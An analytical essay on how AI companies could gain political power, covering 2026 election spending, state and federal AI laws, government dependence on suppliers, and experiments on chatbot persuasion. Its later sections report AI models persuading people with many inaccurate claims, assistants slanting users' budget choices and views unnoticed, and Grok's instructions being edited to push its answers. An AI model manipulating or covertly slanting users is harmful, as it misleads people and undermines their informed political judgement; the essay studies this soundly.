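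Elsewhere the industry's money achieved less. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, two committees spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost, although Republicans usually win the state. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Public First helped to elect Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major AI laws in Colorado and California.

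NDTV Profit reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly over the Bores race.

### What money buys

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compared 1,779 proposed US policy changes between 1981 and 2002 with opinion surveys to test whose preferences predict policy. The government adopted about 18 per cent of the changes that one in five affluent Americans supported, and 45 per cent of those that four in five supported. The average citizen's preferences had almost no effect once Gilens and Page accounted for those of affluent people and interest groups.

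Critics questioned the statistics because affluent and average Americans mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. In 2015, Omar Bashir used simulations to show that the method could badly underestimate the influence of average citizens. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The affluent got their way on 53 per cent of those, which is close enough to half that chance could explain the difference.

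These criticisms weaken the claim that average citizens have no influence, but they are less damaging to Gilens and Page's separate finding that business groups have a lot of it. The study also provides little evidence about billionaires, because its "affluent" Americans were people at the 90th percentile of income.

If money reliably bought policy, companies would presumably spend far more on it. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder examined this puzzle in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Campaigns cost about $3 billion in the 2000 election cycle, when the federal government was spending around $1.8 trillion a year. They also reviewed studies of how donations affected votes in Congress, and about three quarters of the results showed no significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. They concluded that most donors give because they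 like taking part in politics.

Donations could still be a good investment for AI companies even if they rarely change votes. Suppose replacing state laws with one light federal law would be worth $5 billion to the industry. Spending $125 million would then pay off if it raised the chance of such a law by more than 2.5 percentage points. A study of votes in Congress could easily miss an effect that small.

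Donations may also buy officials' attention. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the offices knew the attendees were donors, senior officials took part three to four times as often.

Companies can also get attention without donations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, built a close relationship with President Trump and lobbied for months to sell advanced chips to China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD for Chinese buyers, although none had yet shipped. The timing doesn't prove that the lobbying caused the decision,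 because the administration may have had its own reasons. Members of both parties in Congress are now trying to tighten the rules.

Companies' money is more effective at stopping a law than at passing one. A federal bill has to pass both chambers of Congress and avoid a veto, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. A company that is happy with no federal regulation has to stop a bill at only one of these stages. The same obstacles have so far kept companies from getting Congress to override state AI laws.

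### What legislators don't know

Congress closed its technology advisory office in 1995, and few state legislatures have staff who could evaluate a frontier model. Legislators therefore get much of their information about AI from the people who build it. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mainly help politicians who already agree with them, by supplying research, arguments and drafts. If Hall and Deardorff are right, a company can influence the law without changing anyone's mind, because its help makes a bill more likely to be ready to pass.

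AI companies have an unusual advantage in influencing law because some of the most important facts are secret. Outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally. A car maker's lobbyist also knows more about cars than a legislator does, but anyone can buy a car and test it.

Companies' knowledge can improve a law, but legislators can also investigate questions themselves. When Illinois considered requiring audits of AI companies, the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, and his colleagues looked into whether any firms could carry them out. They found enough specialists and large accounting firms to keep the requirement. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that later amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, but also from Senate Republicans, a safety group and the state's emergency management agency.

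Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, want policymakers to rely less on industry professionals. They fear that AI could concentrate wealth and power until only the façade of democracy remains. To follow their advice, governments would have to pay for more expertise of their own or turn to academics and nonprofits. Some academics and nonprofits also get money from AI companies or their founders.

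### Who wrote the rules of 2026

On 9 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. OpenAI supported them, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

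AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and requires them to be independent of the companies they examine. SB 813 lets the state give some auditors an official credential. Neither law requires AI companies to be audited. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) notes that an audit may help a company that is sued over harm from its model, because SB 813 makes the audit relevant to the case, though not conclusive. The state agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer violations to the attorney general, but it can't use these laws to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

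Newsom may go further. Nine days after signing, he brought forward some of the deadlines and asked experts to consider placing auditors inside AI companies and requiring a government-verified off switch.

Illinois passed a stricter law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028 these large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours and pay for an independent audit every year. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, a network of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make very subjective judgments without national standards.

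The revenue threshold spares smaller rivals the heaviest duties, so a wish to burden them is a weak explanation for large companies' support of the law. But the companies kept a lot of control. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) explains that the audits check whether a developer complies with a safety framework it wrote itself. Legislators also delayed the main duties by a year and made clear that private citizens can't sue under the law. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $3 million per violation. That is 0.6 per cent of yearly revenue for a company just above the threshold, and far less for the leading developers.

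Federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, could make much of this irrelevant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House proposed a single national standard, and Leading the Future's nonprofit urged Congress to adopt it, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*.

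This pressure affected some states before Congress had passed anything. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes how an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. In June, Fiefia won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

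Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements.

The main bill in Congress may now leave states more room to regulate AI developers than it first did. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan proposed letting state laws stricter than the federal one survive. Obernolte had not agreed by the end of the month.

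Companies have a reasonable case for a single national standard. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, argued at a conference in December that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. His association also claims that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. For the concentration of power, it matters most whether a national standard would have a strong enforcer, because without one, pre-emption would take authority from state attorneys general without transferring it to anyone else.

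On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with no enforcer. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee to oversee all three. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the accord sets no common testing method and doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor. The companies are to develop standards among themselves.

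The accord has had some results. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and the companies met on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. The companies are to form internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Public deadlines make it easier to notice a broken promise. The accord also allows for its measures to become law later, in which case the companies would have helped to write their own regulations.

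| Measure | Who proposed it | What companies gained | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Two state legislators | Possible help in lawsuits, with no duty to have an audit | State agency and attorney general, mainly against auditors |
| Illinois' SB 315 | State legislators | A year's delay and no lawsuits by private citizens under the law | State attorney general |
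| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | One Republican and one Democrat in the House | Freedom from some new state duties | Nobody yet, as Congress has not passed it |
| White House Accord | The White House, with six companies | Official approval of self-policing | Nobody |

OpenAI's position wasn't entirely consistent, since it supported the laws in California and Illinois while its president was funding a campaign against differing state laws. On the day Newsom signed the California bills, OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. This could reflect sincere support for regulation, a preference for rules the company helped to shape, or both.

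### Depending on a supplier

Governments could lose power to AI companies even if the companies never lobby. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) describes how this might happen by accident. A company develops AI that is better than top human experts at tasks like cyber operations or military planning, and the government comes to depend on it for important work. The company then controls something the state can't do without, even if nobody at the company wanted political power. Officials may then begin to defer to the advice of the company's internal AI systems, so that institutions such as parliament gradually stop making the country's decisions.

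Outsiders might not notice one company's AI pulling far ahead of its rivals'. If the AI improved mainly through better software, there would be no new data centres to reveal it, and regulators would be trying to follow developments that happened much faster than they could investigate. This scenario is hypothetical, with no real example. It also requires that the government be unable to switch to another supplier while the company's AI is much better than its rivals' for long enough to matter.

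The Pentagon's decision to remove Claude from its systems suggests that the department doesn't yet depend on a single AI developer. But governments find it hard to replace software they have used for a long time. The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026) reports that the department has about 149 financial management systems, some built on 50-year-old code, and is now using AI tools from Palantir and xAI to help reconcile its accounts. These tools give the two companies little leverage today, but the age of the existing systems suggests that the department could keep the suppliers it chooses now for decades.

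Governments also depend on the industry's investment. If AI companies account for much of a country's economic growth, politicians have reason to protect them even if no company asks. In late October, progressive members of the House proposed a resolution against bailing out AI companies if their market value collapsed. Nobody had proposed a bailout, but the members evidently thought a future government might feel obliged to offer one.

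Influence can run in both directions. Huang resigned from Nvidia in November after a scandal, and the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days. The board reinstated him after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed its directors, according to Lau and colleagues. A president who intervenes to keep a company's chief executive in place has power over the company, but he may also be giving that executive's interests more weight than the public's. Senate Democrats have promised to investigate why Trump intervened.

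### Decisions companies make alone

AI companies make some public decisions without going through a government. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it considered it too powerful a cyberweapon, and OpenAI later restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities to selected testers. Company executives therefore chose which banks, software companies and governments would be the first to use a new capability to find weaknesses in their own systems.

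In a precedent from outside AI, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request in 2022 to activate his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. He said he didn't want his company to be complicit in a major act of war. His decision affected the course of the war, but he was a private citizen, so neither Ukrainian nor American voters could remove him for it.

No law yet determines who should have access to a dangerous AI model, so a company that finds its model is dangerous has to decide. Legislators can respond afterwards. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Didech cited Mythos as a reason for SB 315 in Illinois. The law will require large developers to publish how they review a model before deployment and to follow what they have published, but they will still choose their customers.

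Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he is uncomfortable with a few companies making decisions about AI. When an interviewer asked him in 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, he said no one had. In early 2026 he said that power was becoming concentrated in the industry almost by accident.

### Fortunes in the trillions

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagined AI systems that could do the work of a country of geniuses. He suggested that AI companies and the businesses around them might then take in about $3 trillion a year and be worth about $30 trillion, with personal fortunes well into the trillions. At its height, John D. Rockefeller's wealth was about 2 per cent of US output. Amodei calculated that the same share today would be about $600 billion, and noted that Musk was already richer than that.

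He worries most about what this wealth could do to politics. He argues that because data centres already contribute a lot to US growth, the government and the technology companies have too much reason to protect each other's interests. His examples are the companies' reluctance to criticise the government and the government's opposition to regulating AI.

Amodei has an interest in how people see this problem. He would have an enormous fortune himself, and a reputation for candour may help Anthropic attract staff, customers and political allies. His company has also become one of the industry's largest political donors. But his warning gives voters a reason to tax and regulate him, and he and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. His interest is a good reason to check his claims about what Anthropic does, but it matters less for his argument about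 wealth and politics, which anyone can assess.

Musk put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, several times what the two AI networks spent together. His wealth was roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote, so this was like someone with $200,000 spending about $130. If people had fortunes in the trillions, they could spend far more on politics without noticing the cost. However, extra advertising probably has less and less effect, and voters may resent it.

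The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz argues in his book *The Market Power of Technology* (2023) and in further work in 2026 that the United States has been in a second Gilded Age since the 1980s. During the first, in the late nineteenth century, railway and oil magnates dominated American business and had great influence over politicians. In Kurz's account, a company that owns an important technology gains market power, buys up or shuts out its rivals to keep that power, and uses some of the profits to protect itself politically. AI would then be strengthening a process that is already decades old.

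The first Gilded Age ended with reforms. Standard Oil gave $250,000 to William McKinley's presidential campaign in 1896, and in 1907 Congress banned corporate donations to federal campaigns. The Supreme Court ordered the company's break-up in 1911, and two years later constitutional amendments allowed a federal income tax and required the direct election of senators. It is encouraging that voters overcame some very rich opponents. But the break-up came 21 years after Congress passed the antitrust law behind it, and the reformers lived in an economy that needed millions of workers. If AI concentrated power much faster, in an economy that needed fewer workers, reformers would have less time and less leverage.

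### Lost votes and binding law

AI companies still lose often. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the industry asked him to veto it. On 30 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that bars employers from disciplining or dismissing workers based solely on an automated decision. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that a trade union federation sponsored the bill and the state's chamber of commerce led the opposition. Voters in 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

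Public opinion helps explain these defeats. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be much more afraid of opposing voters on AI than of the industry's money. He works for a progressive advocacy group and would like this to be true, but several election results support his claim. Companies probably have more influence over technical details that few voters follow, such as what an audit has to examine.

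Europe has the strongest legal powers over the companies. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, against developers of general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. It can demand documents, carry out its own evaluation of a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, 500 times the maximum in Illinois for one violation.

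The duties in the EU's AI Act apply to a company whether or not it agrees with them. Meta refused in 2025 to sign the voluntary code that explains how developers can comply, but it still has to obey the act. A developer could avoid these duties by leaving the European market, but it would lose many customers. A threat to leave would be more credible if European governments and businesses depended on its models.

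Such laws less clearly cover models that a company never sells. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that most could be read as covering AI that a developer uses only internally. But a regulator would first have to find out that the model existed, and a court would have to accept that reading.

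## Control over what citizens and officials learn and believe

AI companies can lobby legislators openly, but AI may also affect what legislators and voters know before they form an opinion. Suppose a parliament is considering a tax on AI companies. The companies could use chatbots to argue against it with millions of voters. The AI assistants that voters and officials already use could leave out the best arguments for the tax. The companies could forecast the tax's effects much better than the finance ministry can. Or the industry might change so quickly that hardly anyone outside it could tell what the tax would do.

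In this example, only the chatbots depend on someone trying to persuade people. An assistant may have a slant that nobody intended, and a company may have better forecasts simply because it can afford more computing power. Hadshar counts all of these as epistemic interference. Researchers have run many experiments on persuasion and a few on slanted assistants, but they have almost no direct evidence on unequal access to analysis or the speed of change.

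### Persuasion by chatbots

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. Across the conditions tested, the conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that a model with all the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

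The models persuaded people mainly by making a lot of factual claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people have worried about, added less than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring. They found no clear benefit from conversation either, whereas Hackenburg's team found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message.

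Many of the claims were false. Hackenburg's team used AI to check 466,769 of them, compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers, and rated 81 per cent as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to have helped, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Accuracy may have fallen because models that try to make as many claims as possible run out of true ones. David Rand, a senior author of the study, warned in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

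The 2025 study gives some reason to doubt that a few companies will have a monopoly on persuasive AI. The researchers had a small open-weight model generate several possible replies, and trained a second model to pick the one likely to be most persuasive. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a much larger OpenAI model from August 2024. A campaign without access to the best AI might therefore have a very persuasive chatbot.

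*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade others professionally or competitively. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

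| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's advantage over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. They still did 4.1 points worse than the AI. It lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, at about 55 words every minute and a half. Without those limits, it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly. The limits reduced its claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The advantage may therefore be smaller in speech, where words can't be delivered that quickly.

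AI was also better than human canvassers at getting people to donate. Canvassers from a fundraising firm and an AI each asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Rand and others have also tested whether chatbots can change how people feel about candidates, in experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was around four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and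 2020, and the effects in Canada and Poland were larger. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told the models to stick to facts.

### How long the effects last, and whom they reach

Most of the effect of a single conversation seems to disappear within a year. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

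Participants had also signed up for paid surveys, and in the election experiments they knew the AI would try to persuade them. The median conversation in the 2026 opinion experiments lasted 14 minutes, and few people would choose to spend that long arguing about policy with a campaign's chatbot.

A mild slant in a popular assistant could matter more than a highly persuasive campaign chatbot, as a rough calculation with invented audience figures illustrates. If a campaign got 2 per cent of voters to have a conversation that moved them 12.9 points, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.26 points. If the shift among those voters had shrunk to 1.9 points ten months later, the effect on average opinion would be 0.04 points. If half of all voters regularly used an assistant with a slant that moved them by only half a point, average opinion would move by 0.25 points, and the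 effect might last for as long as they kept using it.

Opposing campaigns might also cancel each other out if they all had persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI could still gain influence, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. But they note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

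### Slanted assistants

People usually ask an assistant for help rather than for a political argument, so they may be less wary of being persuaded. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to play a mayor dividing money between four public services, with GPT-3.5 as an adviser. Some participants unknowingly got a version instructed to be liberal or conservative.

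Democrats with the conservative adviser cut education's share of the money by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave 5.5 points more to veterans. Republicans with the liberal adviser cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave 5.0 more to education. Participants who noticed the slant were no less likely to follow it, although those who said they knew more about AI changed their allocations slightly less.

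The same participants also asked the AI about unfamiliar topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. The slant didn't always matter. On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one had already moved people in a liberal direction. The study was small, it used an old model, and participants had nothing at stake, but the budget task is unusually close to a decision an official might make.

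An AI assistant can affect users' opinions even when they don't ask for advice. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes experiments in which people wrote about questions like the death penalty while an AI suggested how to finish their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the writers' views moved towards it. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the research, reports that most of its 2,582 participants did not notice the bias. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift, and that the suggestions changed views more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers think this is because people had in effect written the biased views themselves.

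### How Grok's answers changed

The best-documented case of an owner influencing a widely used assistant is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network, X. In 2025 a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation and disinformation. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns.

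xAI could make such changes quickly by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that new instructions told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes an earlier change that briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed that one on an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI.

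The New York Times tested the effect of these edits by putting 41 political questions to Grok under different versions of its instructions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that they had moved to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues. xAI reversed some changes after Grok made offensive statements, and Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* says that later edits brought Grok closer to neutral.

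Musk could evidently change overnight what Grok told its users, but his control was clumsy and people soon noticed. Nobody has shown that the changes affected users' opinions. A more careful owner might be harder to catch. The Times was able to compare Grok's past instructions, but a developer that trained a slant into the model would leave no such text. *Playing with the dials of belief* (2026) warns that outsiders know little about how the major providers choose their assistants' settings or how often they change them.

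### Better analysis for a few, and change too fast for the rest

A powerful group could gain an advantage without misleading anyone if it understood events much better than others. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argued that AI workers would make it easier to turn money into knowledge as well as labour. Human analysts may take months over a hard question, however much a client pays them. Governments and large technology companies also have a lot of data that other people can't get. She therefore expects a large gap in understanding even if everyone has better tools than today.

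The gap between stronger and weaker AI models would matter less for claims that are easy to check. A journalist with a weaker model can still check whether a quotation is real or a budget adds up. A forecast that blocking a merger would cause an economic collapse, like the one in Hadshar's story about Apex AI, is much harder to check, because the decision will have been made long before anyone knows whether the forecast was right. No one has yet measured well how much political advantage better AI analysis gives.

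Hadshar also worries that companies and armed forces will pay for faster AI research and better weapons before anyone builds equally good tools for understanding the results. Research on persuasion already has trouble keeping up with new models. The newest Anthropic model in the 2026 experiments was Claude Opus 4.6, and by the month of the follow-up survey the company had released Opus 5.5. But rapid progress concentrates power only if some people can work out what is happening sooner than others, and it may confuse executives and presidents as much as voters. Confusion would also make it harder for people to organise against a loss of power.

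### Are these fears exaggerated?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. In their view, demand limits misinformation more than supply does. False stories were already cheap to produce and easy to find, but most people saw few of them because they got their news mainly from mainstream sources. Making the stories more numerous or more convincing would therefore change little. Many similar alarms about earlier technologies had also turned out to be exaggerated.

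Early evidence from elections suggests that AI has so far added little to people's ability to deceive voters. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI-generated political content in elections around the world in 2024. They found that half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI.

Hadshar agrees that AI could make it easier to check facts, and she doesn't claim that the problem is bound to get worse. But she expects most people to get their news through AI instead of directly from mainstream sources, partly because there will be too much information to follow without it. An assistant might still rely on good newspapers, but its developer would influence which of their stories people heard about.

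Hadshar's interviewer, Qureshi, replied that people don't trust AI very much and would hardly expect ChatGPT to be impartial about OpenAI. Hadshar answered that people also came to believe much of what they read on the internet, once they had learned which sites to trust. If assistants were obviously unreliable, people might stop using them, which would limit the damage. She worries more about bias too mild to make people give up a useful product.

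Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument is strong against the fear that fake stories will flood the internet, but weaker against the fear of slanted assistants, because these don't depend on people wanting false stories.

### AI can also correct false beliefs

An AI that can quickly produce many relevant facts can correct people as well as mislead them. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024) that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 per cent, and that the effect lasted at least two months. More recent work, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

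In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to change the minds of 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control works or that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed it to stay truthful. After three rounds of conversation, agreement with the mistaken view had fallen by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

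Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The strongest warning, which also included a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, reduced the effect by 28 per cent. People who read it wrote more and argued back. Such scepticism might partly protect people from a slanted assistant, but here it helped preserve their mistaken beliefs. A politician who disliked an AI's accurate answers could likewise call the AI biased.

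### Judges, journalists and legislators

Hadshar thinks a few groups may matter more than the general public, because they can stop a leader or a company directly. A judge can block an illegal order, a journalist can reveal one, and a legislative committee can demand documents. Voters usually find out about abuses of power from such people. Misleading a few hundred of them could do more damage than shifting the opinions of millions of voters by a fraction of a point, and would be much harder for outsiders to notice.

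In *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (2026), Hadshar argues that if a few people matter most, better tools for them could help even if the public never used them. For example, journalists could use AI to investigate public records, and lawyers could use it to trace where a claim came from. Her note is deliberately one-sided, but she admits that some of these tools, such as automated forecasting, could also help people who want more power.

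As evidence, she notes that leaders who weakened democracies in the past often tried to control information. One study she cites found that freedom of expression and the freedom of civil society usually decline first. Other scholars think the first step is the capture of courts and law enforcement, or the weakening of the separation of powers. Control of information may therefore follow a loss of checks on power rather than cause it.

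Officials already use AI assistants. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked them for a second opinion. That October, two US federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft court orders containing serious errors. Lawyers in the cases had spotted the mistakes, and the judges withdrew the orders. This is some evidence that courts can catch an AI's mistakes when opposing lawyers have a reason to look for them. A relevant precedent that the AI had left out might be harder to notice.

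The experiments show that AI can change what individuals say they believe, how much they give to charity and how they would divide an imaginary budget, but not that it can change what a court, newspaper or parliament does. Institutions can correct one person's mistakes. Judges hear both sides and can be overruled on appeal, editors check reporters' work, and legislators have opponents who want to prove them wrong. But these safeguards work best when people make different mistakes. If both sides' lawyers, the judge's clerks and the appeal court all relied on the same slanted assistant, they might miss the same argument. Researchers could test this with mock trials and appeals, giving everyone the same assistant in some and different assistants in others.

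## Whether those who would lose power could stop it

Nearly everyone would lose if a handful of people came to make all the important decisions. Voters would lose their say, most billionaires would lose influence, and rival AI companies might lose their business. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Qureshi told Hadshar that her main remaining doubt was why the majority wouldn't win if almost nobody wants extreme concentration of power and old institutions exist to prevent it.

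Hadshar accepts part of this in her profile for 80,000 Hours. She counts the shared interest in stopping the concentration of power as a reason for optimism, and expects people who have power today to try very hard to keep it if they can tell what is going on. But they would also have to agree on when to act and trust each other to do it.

### Why people with a common interest may not act together

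An example with invented numbers shows how people can fail to defend something they all want. Suppose a leader makes 20 small changes to the law, and each takes 2 units of influence from a senator. She would lose 10 units by resisting, perhaps because her party would stop supporting her. If she considers the changes one at a time, she never resists, and she ends up losing 40 units.

Even a senator who sees where the changes are leading needs allies. Suppose that joining a successful resistance would leave her 20 better off than standing aside, and joining a failed one would leave her 80 worse off. If p is the chance that enough others join for it to succeed, she should join only if 20p > 80(1 − p), which means p must be above 0.8. If the leader offers her a reward worth 10 for standing aside, p must be above 0.9. Every senator might want the resistance to succeed and still stay out because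 she doubts that enough others will join.

The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that constitutions help with this problem, because a clear rule lets everyone see at the same moment that a ruler has gone too far. Giving an AI company a seat on a government committee doesn't break such a rule, as cancelling an election would.

Hadshar gives several reasons why today's elites might not organise in time. Other problems would seem more urgent to them, such as unemployment, the threat of war, or a dispute over whether AI systems deserve rights. They might not know who had the best models or the most computing power, or what the largest companies and governments had agreed in private. She adds that elites are divided over whether to push for safer AI, even though existential risks, which threaten everyone's survival or long-term future, seem bad for them too.

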